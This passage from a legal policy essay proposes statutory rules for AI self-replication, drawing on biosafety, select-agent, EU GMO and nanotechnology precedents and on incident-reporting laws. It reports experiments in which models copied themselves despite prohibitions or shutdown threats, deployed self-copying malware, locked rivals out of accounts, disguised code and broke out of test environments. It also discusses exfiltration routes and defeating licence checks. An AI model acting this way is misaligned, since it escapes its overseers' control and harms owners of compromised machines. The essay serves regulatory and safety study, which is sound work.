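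A variation on the first setting is more useful to a lawyer because it made copying a breach of instructions. Zhang and colleagues told four of the models not to use any cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying, OpenAI's o4-mini copied in two trials instead of nine, and a version of Qwen3-32B still copied in nine. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models all stopped, but in their results Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in all ten trials, though never more than the task needed. When the researchers added a threat of shutdown, o4-mini copied in three trials instead of two. They treat this as a sign that self-preservation can override a prohibition, but a difference of one trial is very weak evidence.

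In August 2026, Claude agents deployed self-copying malware that nobody had asked for, in an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three instances of the same model had to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others at first. The researchers ran this 120 times with each model, for four hours at a time. The agents soon decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they locked one another out of accounts and deployed the malware. Anthropic does not say how often the malware appeared. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, while in most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled.

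The instructions made a conflict inevitable but did not ask for an attack. The agents already had access to the machine they were fighting over, and Anthropic does not report that any model copied itself. The malware therefore falls outside paragraph (2) of the specimen clause, which requires a working agent. The experiment still provides evidence about motive, because the agents turned to self-copying code to finish an ordinary job.

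Anthropic had predicted something similar in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, where it wrote that if the model ever tried to exfiltrate itself, the most likely cause would be an extreme workaround for an obstacle in a task. Anthropic did not expect the model to hide such an attempt. The August results give some reason to doubt that second prediction, since some agents disguised their malicious code as another agent's work.

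The agents in Shanghai had a task that called for extra instances, which may explain why the results there seem to contradict AISI's finding of no spontaneous replication attempts by the end of 2025. AISI also judged that models were unlikely to succeed at replication in real-world conditions. It describes searching more than 2,700 test transcripts for sandbagging, but it doesn't describe a similar search for copying attempts in its section on replication. Even if AISI had searched that many transcripts for copying attempts and found none, the true rate could still be as high as one attempt in 700 runs, by the Wilson formula in the previous section. At that rate, there would be about 1,400 attempts a day on a service handling a million agent sessions a day.

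### Borrowing from the criminal law of attempt

Criminal law already allows the state to act before anyone completes a crime. Under England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person is guilty of an attempt if they intend to commit an offence and do something "more than merely preparatory" towards it. The Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, requires a "substantial step".

A replication rule could draw a similar line between preparation and attempt. A model would cross that line when it starts transferring files, but not when it only mentions escape in its reasoning.

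The law on impossible attempts is also useful here. In 1986 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of Pyare Shivpuri, who thought he was dealing in illegal drugs when the substance was harmless vegetable matter. Apollo's models similarly copied something they wrongly took to be themselves. The Model Penal Code sensibly lets a court reduce the offence, or in extreme cases dismiss it, if the attempt was so unlikely to succeed that neither the act nor the person is a danger to the public.

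The comparison fails on intent. English law is stricter about intent for an attempt than for some completed crimes. Attempted murder requires an intention to kill, while murder requires only an intention to cause serious injury. A prosecutor can infer a person's intention from what they said and did, but a model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence of why it acted. Zhang and colleagues score agents on a milestone called "intent activation", which an agent reaches when it checks how many instances are running and decides to add more. The term may fairly describe planning, but the agent was planning to relieve an overloaded service.

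Even if a court could establish what a model intended, the legal duty would fall on its developer, who may not have shared that intent. Punishing the model would serve no obvious purpose. An attempt matters because it helps predict what the model will do next, and the circumstances are more useful for that prediction than blame is. Similarly, when a defendant claims entrapment, American courts ask whether the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime before officials suggested it. Apollo's instructions pushed the models towards copying, so the attempts reveal less about how those models would behave in normal use than if they had copied in spite of a prohibition, as Qwen3-32B did.

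A statute can therefore define an attempt without mentioning intent:

> **Illustration**
>
> (8) An AI system *attempts replication* if, without an instruction to copy itself, it starts to put a model or an agent on a computer that it has no permission to use for that purpose. This definition applies regardless of the system's reasons or whether the copy could have worked. In a test, the instructions given to the system determine what it has permission to do.

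This covers Apollo's models and the Shanghai agents that made copies after the researchers told them not to use the cluster's resources. It leaves out the agents that added instances when nobody had forbidden it, and the malware in Anthropic's experiment, which carried neither a model nor an agent. Computer crime law is better suited to such malware.

### Four combinations of ability and conduct

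If a rule defines both ability and attempts, each model falls into one of four groups. The examples in the table are approximate because the researchers supplied the computers in every case.

| Ability and conduct | Nearest example | Duty it warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Able and tried | The agent in the Fudan experiment that copied itself to another device when faced with an update | Stop the runs involved, secure the weights, and hold back release until the developer shows what would prevent a repeat |
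| Able but did not try | Llama 3.1 70B, which copied itself in half of Fudan's trials but launched nothing under Shanghai's termination threat | Keep permanent safeguards suited to the ability |
| Tried but unable | The models in Apollo's 2024 tests | Investigate, keep the records and test the model's ability again |
| Neither | Llama 3.1 8B, which did not even check its service's status under the termination threat | None beyond routine testing |

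A model that can replicate and has tried to do so warrants the strictest response, because only outside barriers can stop it from making a working copy. The developer should not have to wait for proof that the model has a hidden goal, since a copy made as a reckless shortcut would be just as hard to find and remove.

The hardest cases are models that are able to replicate but have not tried. Their developers can fairly say that they are being regulated for something their models have never done. But a model's behaviour in one situation is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Llama 3.1 70B launched no instances under the termination threat, yet it launched them in seven of ten trials when its service was merely overloaded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never made more copies than necessary in the overload setting, but it did in seven of ten trials under the threat. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness*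 that models may also behave better when they recognise a test. And a model's own inclination matters little if someone releases it deliberately.

Greater ability also makes a rare inclination more dangerous. If a model tries to copy itself once in every 100,000 sessions, it will make about 100 attempts in ten million sessions. At Claude Opus 4's success rate in Palisade's test, about six of those attempts would produce a working copy, compared with about 81 at Opus 4.6's rate. Both rates come from easy targets, so the real numbers should be lower. Anthropic similarly rated Claude Mythos Preview as riskier than its earlier models because it was more capable, even though it seemed better aligned than any of them.

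A model that tried to escape but could not have succeeded calls for a lighter response. For example, withholding models from the public because of Apollo's results would have been excessive, since those models had no access to their weights. The developer should still find out what prompted the attempt and whether a better harness would have made it work. If a successor has the same inclination, the developer may have little time to act, given how quickly Claude improved in Palisade's test.

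Llama 3.1 8B, in the fourth group, failed at the first step in all ten trials, so nobody can tell what it would have done if it had understood its situation. A result of "neither" often means only that a model was too weak to show whether it was inclined to escape. That weakness is a good reason to impose no extra duties now, but a developer should not cite the result as evidence that a stronger version would behave well.

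A model's measured ability should therefore determine the developer's permanent duties, and an escape attempt should add urgent ones. A record without attempts should never cancel a duty that follows from ability, but it can count in the developer's favour as part of a safety case, along with evidence about monitoring and security.

### The incentive not to look

If an observed attempt triggers burdensome duties, developers can most easily avoid them by running fewer tests. The lowest rate in Apollo's results was 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a developer that runs the scenario ten times has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing an attempt, while one that runs it a thousand times has about a 95 per cent chance. The more careful developer would probably face the stricter duties while the other avoided them, even if their models were identical. A developer could also train its model to stop mentioning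 escape in its reasoning, which would make attempts harder to notice without necessarily making them rarer.

Developers would also publish less. Anthropic chose to publish its August experiment, which reflects badly on its models. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, it also raised its rating of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity tests. If such a change automatically delayed a release, a developer would have a strong reason not to raise its rating.

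Rules based on ability create some of the same incentive, but paragraphs (6) and (7) reduce it by requiring a test and counting missing evidence against the developer. For rules based on attempts, a legislature could similarly require a set number of runs in scenarios that an outside evaluator chooses. The evaluator should keep some scenarios secret so the developer cannot train its model to behave well in them.

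The developer also needs protection when these tests find something. There are precedents in other fields. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the federal hacking law. In American aviation, a pilot who promptly reports an accidental breach of the rules can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not extend to accidents or crimes. A replication statute could combine the two ideas:

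> **Illustration**
>
> (9) A model's attempt to replicate in a good-faith test is not grounds for penalizing its developer. A test is in good faith if the developer planned it in writing, took reasonable steps to isolate it, and gives the regulator the full record of any attempt. The regulator may still require safeguards if the model is able to replicate. This paragraph does not limit the rights of anyone outside the test who suffers harm.

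The written plan prevents a developer from calling a careless product launch a test after it goes wrong. The last sentence is needed because isolation can fail, as it did in the AISI exercise. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) describes how agents in that exercise took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts. The people affected never agreed to take part, so they should be able to claim compensation even if the testers acted in good faith.

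Paragraph (9) does not remove the incentive entirely. A regulator that learns of an attempt by a capable model must be free to hold that model back, and the delay could cost the developer more than a fine. Required tests deal with much of this problem, because the developer cannot avoid running them. But they do little to encourage exploratory research such as Anthropic's experiment with competing agents, which no regulator would have thought to require. A regulator could encourage such work by letting developers that find and explain an attempt use the research in their safety cases, and by imposing stricter monitoring on developers that have done no research of their own.

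## Choosing the duties, with rules for organisms and nanotechnology as models

The specimen clause currently requires a developer to test its model and hand over the results, but it does not specify what the developer must do if the model can replicate. Other fields have already chosen duties for things that copy themselves. Biologists have worked under such rules since the 1970s, and nanotechnologists wrote some for a machine that nobody had built.

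### Recombinant DNA: containment matched to risk

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that an altered microbe could escape and multiply, and in July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in certain experiments. The following February, researchers met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause. According to *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), they agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers that matched the estimated risk.

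The statement describes four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered before leaving. Berg and colleagues expected more protection from biological barriers, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, but insisted that researchers test these "disarmed" strains before relying on them. Some experiments, including work with toxin genes, had to wait for better containment. Berg and colleagues wanted precautions to be strictest at the beginning and to change as scientists learned more.

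The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of this research, issued guidelines based on these ideas in 1976. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* defines a recombinant molecule as one that is made by joining pieces of nucleic acid and that "can replicate in a living cell". NIH later extended the guidelines to synthetic molecules. A biosafety committee at each institution reviews the work and its containment, and NIH can suspend or end the funding of an institution that breaks the rules. According to *NIH Guidelines Overview*, an institution that takes any NIH money for such research must follow the guidelines in all of that research, whoever funds it. A company that takes none is free to ignore them, although Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977 that made them binding on companies in the city.

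The epidemics some people feared from ordinary gene cloning never came, but this may only mean that the work was safer than they thought. The record on compliance is mixed. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without approval, and NIH cut some of his funding. Compliance with reporting rules was much worse. After teenager Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, NIH found that researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events in trials that used the same type of virus.

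NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a new policy to replace the guidelines, with public comments accepted until 19 October. According to Lingenfelter's *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* (2026), the policy would extend oversight to a wider range of biohazards and match the level of review to the risk. After fifty years, NIH is moving from a trigger based on how scientists made an organism towards one based on how dangerous it is.

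### Select agents: a list and registered holders

In 1995 an Ohio man, Larry Wayne Harris, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. Possessing them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating shipments of listed pathogens and toxins, which US law calls select agents. In 2002, after the anthrax letters, Congress extended the rules to possession.

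Possessing any of about sixty listed agents and toxins triggers the rules. A laboratory that holds one must register with the federal government, submit its staff to FBI checks, get approval for each transfer and report any loss or release at once. Unregistered possession can lead to five years in prison. The rules do not apply to a listed microbe in its natural environment until someone collects or cultivates it.

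Inspectors have enforced these duties. They suspended Texas A&M University's select-agent research in 2007 after it failed to report a worker's infection, and the university later paid $1 million. But registration does not prevent mistakes. In 2015 the US Army discovered that a registered laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for years, believing it had killed the spores. Lists also go out of date. The virus that causes Covid-19 was not on the list when the pandemic began, and in 2021 the government added only laboratory hybrids that combine it with the earlier SARS virus.

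### Consent before release in the European Union

EU Directive 2001/18 defines an organism as a biological entity "capable of replication or of transferring genetic material". It applies when someone has altered an organism's genes in a way that does not occur naturally and wants to release it into the environment. According to the preamble, release needs special treatment because living organisms may reproduce, cross borders and have irreversible effects.

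Anyone planning a field trial must assess the risks, notify the national authority and wait for written consent. The authority normally has 90 days to answer. Selling the organism requires a separate consent, which lasts at most ten years and comes with a duty to monitor. The preamble calls for a step-by-step approach, in which developers reduce containment and increase scale only if the previous step went well.

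National authorities enforce the directive. Political disagreement has made consent to grow crops very hard to get, and most companies that applied were stopped. For years, EU farmers have grown only one genetically modified crop commercially, a maize first approved in 1998. But the directive did not stop garden centres from selling genetically modified orange petunias without consent, because the sellers didn't know they needed it. The sales continued until a Finnish plant scientist noticed the flowers and the authorities acted in 2017.

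### Nanotechnology: rules for a machine that did not exist

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that machines built from individual molecules might one day copy themselves out of control. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, held a workshop in 1999 to write guidelines for preventing this. The June 2000 version includes the principle that "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment."

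The guidelines suggest several ways to build this limit into a machine. It could depend on a "vitamin" not found in nature, stop working on a set date, or receive its instructions by broadcast instead of carrying them. Designers could also encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would destroy it, preventing the machine from evolving. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, argue that control by broadcast virtually rules out replication outside a highly artificial setting.

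Nobody enforced the guidelines. In 2004 the Foresight Institute turned them into scorecards on which developers, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5, and it proposed insurance discounts for companies that complied. By then the institute was also advising manufacturers not to use self-replicating machines, because Drexler and Chris Phoenix had shown how molecular manufacturing could work without them. Jacobstein, the guidelines' main author, admits in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made the guidelines hard for industry to accept.

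Since no such machine existed, the guidelines have no record of compliance or failure. They did identify design choices early, when designs would have been easy to change. Legislators writing rules for AI are starting later, after models have already been built.

| Rules | Trigger | Main duty | Enforcer | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | Joined DNA that can replicate in a cell, and later synthetic DNA | Committee review and matching containment | NIH, through funding | Widely adopted, but reporting was poor in gene therapy |
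| US select-agent rules | Possession of a listed agent | Registration, staff checks, approved transfers | Federal inspectors and prosecutors | Real penalties, but also serious accidents |
| EU Directive 2001/18 | Release of a genetically altered organism | Risk assessment and prior consent | National authorities | Few crops grown; some unauthorised sales |
| Foresight guidelines | Any artificial replicator | Built-in limits on copying | None | Untested |

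Every living thing can replicate, so each of the three biological rules applies only if an organism also meets a second condition, such as being genetically altered or being on a list of dangerous agents. An AI statute also needs a second condition, because many ordinary coding models could probably meet paragraph (4) of the specimen clause.

### How far a model resembles an organism

Bacteria mutate as they divide, so a harmless strain may not stay harmless. Model weights copy exactly, and simple software can detect a single wrong digit in a 119-gigabyte file, so a regulator's test of one copy applies to all of them. The harness is less stable. Guan and colleagues several times saw their worm rewrite its own code after it had failed to break into a machine or copy itself. Unlike mutations, which are random and mostly useless, an agent's edits to its own code are meant to fix a problem.

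A model also needs a suitable processor, just as a microbe needs a suitable host. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years, most of them with enough memory for the worm's model. Few of these are likely to be both reachable and badly protected. But moving a model between them is far easier than moving a pathogen, which has to travel in a vial that an inspector can intercept. At one gigabit a second, the model's 119-gigabyte file takes about 16 minutes to transfer.

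Making an AI depend on a digital key seems most similar to making bacteria depend on a special nutrient. After Asilomar, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss built a strain of *E. coli* that could not grow without a chemical rarely found outside the laboratory. An early version survived without it by producing a protective slime, so he removed that ability too. NIH required that fewer than one cell in 100 million survive outside the laboratory. In 2015 George Church's group at Harvard reported bacteria that depended on an artificial amino acid, and found none that could grow without it among hundreds of billions of cells.

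A developer could similarly make a model's software check with a licence server before it runs. This safeguard is easier to defeat, however, because a programmer can find the licence check and delete it, while a bacterium escapes its dependence only if the right mutations happen by chance. The programmer can then give the altered version to everyone else. An agent that can rewrite its own harness might delete the check without a programmer's help.

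Dependence works only if the copy lacks something it needs. A closed model already meets this condition for its users, who never hold the weights. This resembles the broadcast design that Freitas and Merkle recommend. A developer can also protect against theft by encrypting the stored weights and keeping the key in secure hardware, so that a stolen file is useless without the key. But the weights must be decrypted to run the model, so an intruder who reaches the working memory may be able to copy them.

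An open-weight model cannot depend on a key in this way, because publishing the weights releases everything needed to run it. Air and colleagues point out that each Qwen copy could run without outside help once the transfer had finished. A statute that required real dependence on an authorised service would in effect ban open weights, and lawmakers should say so if that is their aim.

### Containment during tests

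The lessons of Asilomar apply most directly to AI experiments, because organisers can seal off the place where they run a test. Guan and colleagues ran their worm inside virtual machines and placed every safeguard in the software that controls those machines, where the agent could not reach the safeguards. They blocked outgoing traffic by default, supplied stored copies of downloads so that the network seemed to have internet access, and used a cryptographic check to stop the worm from running anywhere else by accident.

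The researchers had to design new procedures with their university because none existed for such research. They recommend that independent experts review containment plans separately from the science, and that minimum standards cover isolation, monitoring and shutdown. A legislature could assign this review to committees like those that oversee recombinant DNA research. A test of one step, such as installing inference software, would need only ordinary precautions, while a test in which copies make further copies would need the strictest.

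Such a duty would be much less burdensome than a limit on releases, and two failures in 2026 show the need for it. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, and a misunderstanding left Anthropic's models connected to the internet. A committee might not have foreseen the first failure, but it could require developers to check network connections.

### Six duties compared

The least burdensome duty is to notify a regulator, which tells it which models can replicate and who holds them. Judging by the gene therapy figures, developers will probably under-report unless someone audits them. Notice also needs to come early enough for the regulator to respond, as it does before an EU field trial. If a developer sends notice on the day it publishes the weights, the regulator is too late to affect the release.

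Outside testing deals with a weakness in the NIH system, where each institution appoints the committee that reviews its own work. An outside evaluator could repeat some of the developer's runs and try a better harness. The evaluator would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and would have to protect it as carefully as the developer does.

Secure storage suits only closed models, because it serves no purpose once a developer publishes the weights. The select-agent rules offer a good pattern, with named holders, checks on staff, approval for transfers and prompt reports of loss. Rules for weights should also limit outgoing data. If a server could send out only one megabit a second, copying the 119-gigabyte file would take 11 days instead of 16 minutes, which would give the operator a much better chance to notice. An attacker could still split the file across many servers, so someone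 would have to monitor their total outgoing data.

A licence would let a regulator refuse permission or attach conditions. It could expire, as consent to market an organism does in the EU, so that the developer has to return with new evidence. But the history of modified crops shows that licensing can become a ban in practice if officials cannot agree on what is safe enough. Large developers could also afford the process more easily than small ones.

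| Duty | Nearest precedent | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Notification of EU field trials | Useful before and after release | Useful mainly before release |
| Outside testing | NIH biosafety committees | Can be repeated as harnesses improve | Can be repeated, but a bad result comes too late to stop publication |
| Secure storage | Select-agent rules | Protects against theft and self-exfiltration | Works only until publication |
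| Built-in dependence | Curtiss's bacteria; Foresight's "vitamins" | Already present for customers; encryption extends it | Incompatible with publishing complete weights |
| Licence | EU consent | Regulator can withdraw it | Regulator can refuse it but cannot undo a release |
| Ban | Experiments deferred at Asilomar | Enforceable against known developers | Hard to enforce against people who already have the file |

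### A ban or graded duties

Scientists and campaigners have called for a ban on AI systems that can replicate. The Foresight Institute considered a similar ban on dangerous nanotechnology and rejected it. It argued that a 100 per cent effective ban might remove the risk, but a 99.99 per cent effective ban would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. Jacobstein adds that countries violated the treaty against biological weapons on a massive scale from the start.

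The argument is stronger for replicators than for most dangers, because a single release can produce many copies. But people who ignore a ban will also ignore a licensing requirement or a duty to give notice, and nobody concludes from this that there should be no rules. A ban that most people obey still reduces the number of groups that might make a mistake. Its main drawback is that it stops careful researchers from learning how to defend against the groups that ignore it.

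Jacobstein also observes that controls on nuclear weapons have been partly effective because the raw materials are scarce. In AI, training the most powerful models takes large numbers of advanced processors, so governments could find many of the companies that do it. Running a 27-billion-parameter model takes only one processor, which anyone can rent. Governments might therefore be able to enforce a ban on such training for a time, but probably not a ban on possessing a small model's weights.

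American policy on dangerous pathogens now combines the two approaches. Lingenfelter reports that a new government-wide policy prohibits federal support for gain-of-function research that it defines as dangerous and requires stronger review for other high-risk work. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Scientists gave the policy mixed reviews, and even some supporters of tighter rules feared that its vague wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). A ban needs an especially clear boundary because it leaves no room for a lesser response in doubtful cases.

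For AI, the clearest boundary is around conduct. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to send out an agent that copies itself onto other people's computers without their consent. The ability to replicate is harder to ban because it comes largely from skills that people want in a coding agent. Graded duties suit it better, and the grade should rise with the ability to spread. There is a precedent in gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a population faster than normal inheritance allows. NIH (2024) revised its guidelines to clarify the minimum containment for organisms that carry them. The specimen clause could add:

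> **Illustration**
>
> (10) If a model is capable of replication, its developer must notify the regulator at least 60 days before release, let an outside evaluator repeat the tests, and protect any unpublished weights against theft and self-exfiltration. If a copy made by the model can make another working copy, the developer may not publish the weights without the regulator's consent. The regulator must consider both the risk that the model adds and the total risk if other developers published similar models.
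>
> (11) No one may knowingly start an AI system to carry out unauthorised replication, except in a good-faith test under paragraph (9).

Paragraph (10) puts the strictest duty on the developers of models like Qwen3.6-27B, whose copies made further copies in Palisade's chain. Paragraph (10) would not apply to weights already public. A regulator might refuse consent too readily, so the statute should set a deadline for the regulator's decision and allow an appeal. Paragraph (11) applies to anyone, including a person who uses a model that no developer can now control.

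### Small models and the training threshold

Several of the models in the 2026 experiments had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and training them may have taken too little compute for existing laws to apply.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same amount for Qwen3.6-27B, the total would be

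6 × (27 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 operations.

This is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about one-seventeenth of California's threshold of 10^26. To reach California's threshold, a developer would need to train a 27-billion-parameter model on about 620 trillion tokens. The larger Qwen model may have used even less compute, because it activates only about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each token. With the same assumption about training text, it would need about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, would therefore still cover neither model.

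A threshold of 10^24 would cover them, but also many models that cannot replicate. That is acceptable if crossing the threshold triggers only the inexpensive tests of separate steps in paragraph (6). The threshold would still miss some small models, particularly those that needed less training because they learned from a stronger model's outputs.

After a model is published, it is hard to find anyone who can carry out the developer's duties. The developer cannot recall the files or change the copies on other people's machines. A regulator could not register everyone who has downloaded a popular model the way it registers laboratories that hold anthrax. Someone with no connection to the developer may supply the harness, and the stolen computer may belong to someone who has never heard of the model. Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls by AI companies would not stop a worm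 like theirs, because it never uses the companies' services.

### What lawmakers can still do

The best time to impose a duty on the developer of an open model is before release. The EU's step-by-step approach to organisms could work here. The developer would first offer the model through its own servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access, and would publish the weights only after outside evaluators had tried to make the model replicate with the best available harness. A few months of this would catch some problems, but not an ability that only a later harness brings out, so evaluators should leave a margin between what a model can do in tests and what would require consent.

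This approach also depends on where the developer is. A country can punish a domestic company that skips the steps, but a foreign developer can publish the weights elsewhere, and users in the country can still download them. The approach will work much better if the countries with leading open-weight developers, above all China and the United States, adopt similar rules.

Legal duties on hosting companies can help control some agents after release, because a copy that rents a server must rent it from a company. These duties are less effective against copies running on hacked machines. The remaining defence against those copies is to make machines harder to break into.

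Hardening does not have to reach every machine. As in the earlier branching process, let each copy try *k* targets and succeed at each ordinary one with probability *p*. If a share *h* of the targets resist every attack, each copy makes *kp*(1 − *h*) new copies on average, and the population tends to shrink if

*h* > 1 − 1/(*kp*).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how many people to vaccinate. With a success rate of 19 per cent and eight targets per copy, *kp* is 1.52, so hardening a little over a third of the machines would be enough. With fifty targets per copy, almost 90 per cent would need hardening. The formula assumes that copies pick targets at random and waste attempts on the protected ones. A clever agent would learn to avoid those, so hardening some machines would do less to protect the rest.

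Network owners can also reduce *k* by dividing a network into small segments, which limits how many machines an intruder can try from any one machine. Guan and colleagues let every machine in their test network reach every other, which they call a worst case. Faster patching reduces *p*. Lawmakers can require some of these measures without mentioning AI. British law has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices since 2024, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will impose broader security duties on manufacturers from December 2027. Neither law will do much to protect cheap television boxes already in people's homes, whose makers may have stopped issuing updates.

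Some people would go further and release defensive agents. Clark suggests that humans may need AI agents that act as white blood cells on the internet. Jacobstein similarly proposed an "immune system" against hostile nanotechnology, but warned that attackers might turn it against its owners. In 2003, an unknown programmer tried something similar by releasing the Welchia worm to remove another worm, Blaster, and install Microsoft's patch. Welchia flooded networks with traffic and disrupted the US State Department's network. Under paragraph (3) of the specimen clause, a defensive agent that copied itself onto strangers' computers would be replicating without authorisation, however helpful its purpose, though owners who wanted the protection could install it themselves.

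## Reporting stolen weights and loss of control

Owners can change their passwords and investigators can search for copies only after someone tells them that a model has been stolen or has escaped. The developer is often the first to know and may prefer not to say so. California, New York and the European Union have therefore passed laws that require developers to report some incidents. Under the California and New York laws, however, developers must report a theft of model weights only if someone is hurt as a result.

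### Incidents and deadlines

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a frontier developer must report:

- **Weights:** unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, on the scale of the law's thresholds for casualties and property damage.
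- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

The developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule also applies only to critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover every imminent danger. If thieves copy a model's weights and are about to use them in an attack, the theft doesn't become a critical safety incident until someone is injured, so neither deadline applies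 before then.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four definitions. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the Act, a developer must report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original Act on 19 December 2025 and lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

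The amendment also dropped the original bill's coverage of theft, escape and loss of control that had not yet caused harm, as San Francisco Public Press described in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Illinois has since adopted the narrow definition too, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the deadlines. A company that has signed the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within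 five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was injured. The code's examples of such a breach are cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights, including self-exfiltration. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company must then provide an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

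The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Theft or exfiltration of weights | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Same as California | Yes, under the code |
| Reportable without harm | Deception that materially increases catastrophic risk | Same as California | Serious cybersecurity breach, under the code |
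| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 5 days for exfiltration or a cyberattack; 2 for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
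| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Every 4 weeks, then a final report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws require every developer above their training threshold to report, but only those that are also above the revenue threshold can be fined. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the European Commission can now also demand documents, access to models and corrective measures.

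### Choices in drafting the duty

When a model's weights leave a data centre, the developer may at first see only an unusual transfer. It could take weeks to find out whether an intruder, an employee or the model itself sent the file. The Californian definition sensibly does not depend on who sent it, and the EU code names exfiltration both by people and by the model. If a statute covered only theft by people, a developer could delay reporting until it had ruled out the model.

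All three texts are weaker when no weights leave the developer. In Palisade's tests, Claude installed Qwen on the target machine, so none of Claude's own weights moved. If this happened on a stranger's computer, it would count as a cyberattack under the EU code, but SB 53 would require a report only if someone was hurt or the model had deceived Anthropic. Developers of open-weight models are also unlikely to report incidents, because they seldom know who is running their models. A duty to report unauthorised copies therefore has to cover operators too.

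Whether a rule covers near misses or only actual harm matters more than how many days it allows for reporting. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In late 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misread a landing instruction and narrowly cleared a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Partly as a result, NASA began collecting confidential reports from the whole industry in 1976.

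The case for early reporting is even stronger for stolen weights, since the thief can copy them again at any time. If reporting is required only after an injury, the developer must also connect the injury to the theft, which is very difficult when the thief runs the model on private machines.

Drafters also have to decide how to treat tests. California and New York exclude deception that a test was designed to elicit, and they are right to, because researchers routinely provoke such behaviour. But the best-known incidents of 2026 began in tests and reached other people's computers. Arnold and Llerena expect developers' internal models to be more capable than their public ones and often to run with fewer safeguards. A better rule would exempt a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

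Finally, a reporting deadline can start when a developer suspects an incident or when it confirms one. Under California's rule, a developer can argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until its investigation is complete. New York's reasonable-belief test makes that argument harder. The EU code likewise applies once a company suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the breach. Early reports will sometimes be wrong, so they should be short. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a full report would interfere with containing the incident, the developer could send a simple notice first and the details later.

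### Anthropic's four incidents

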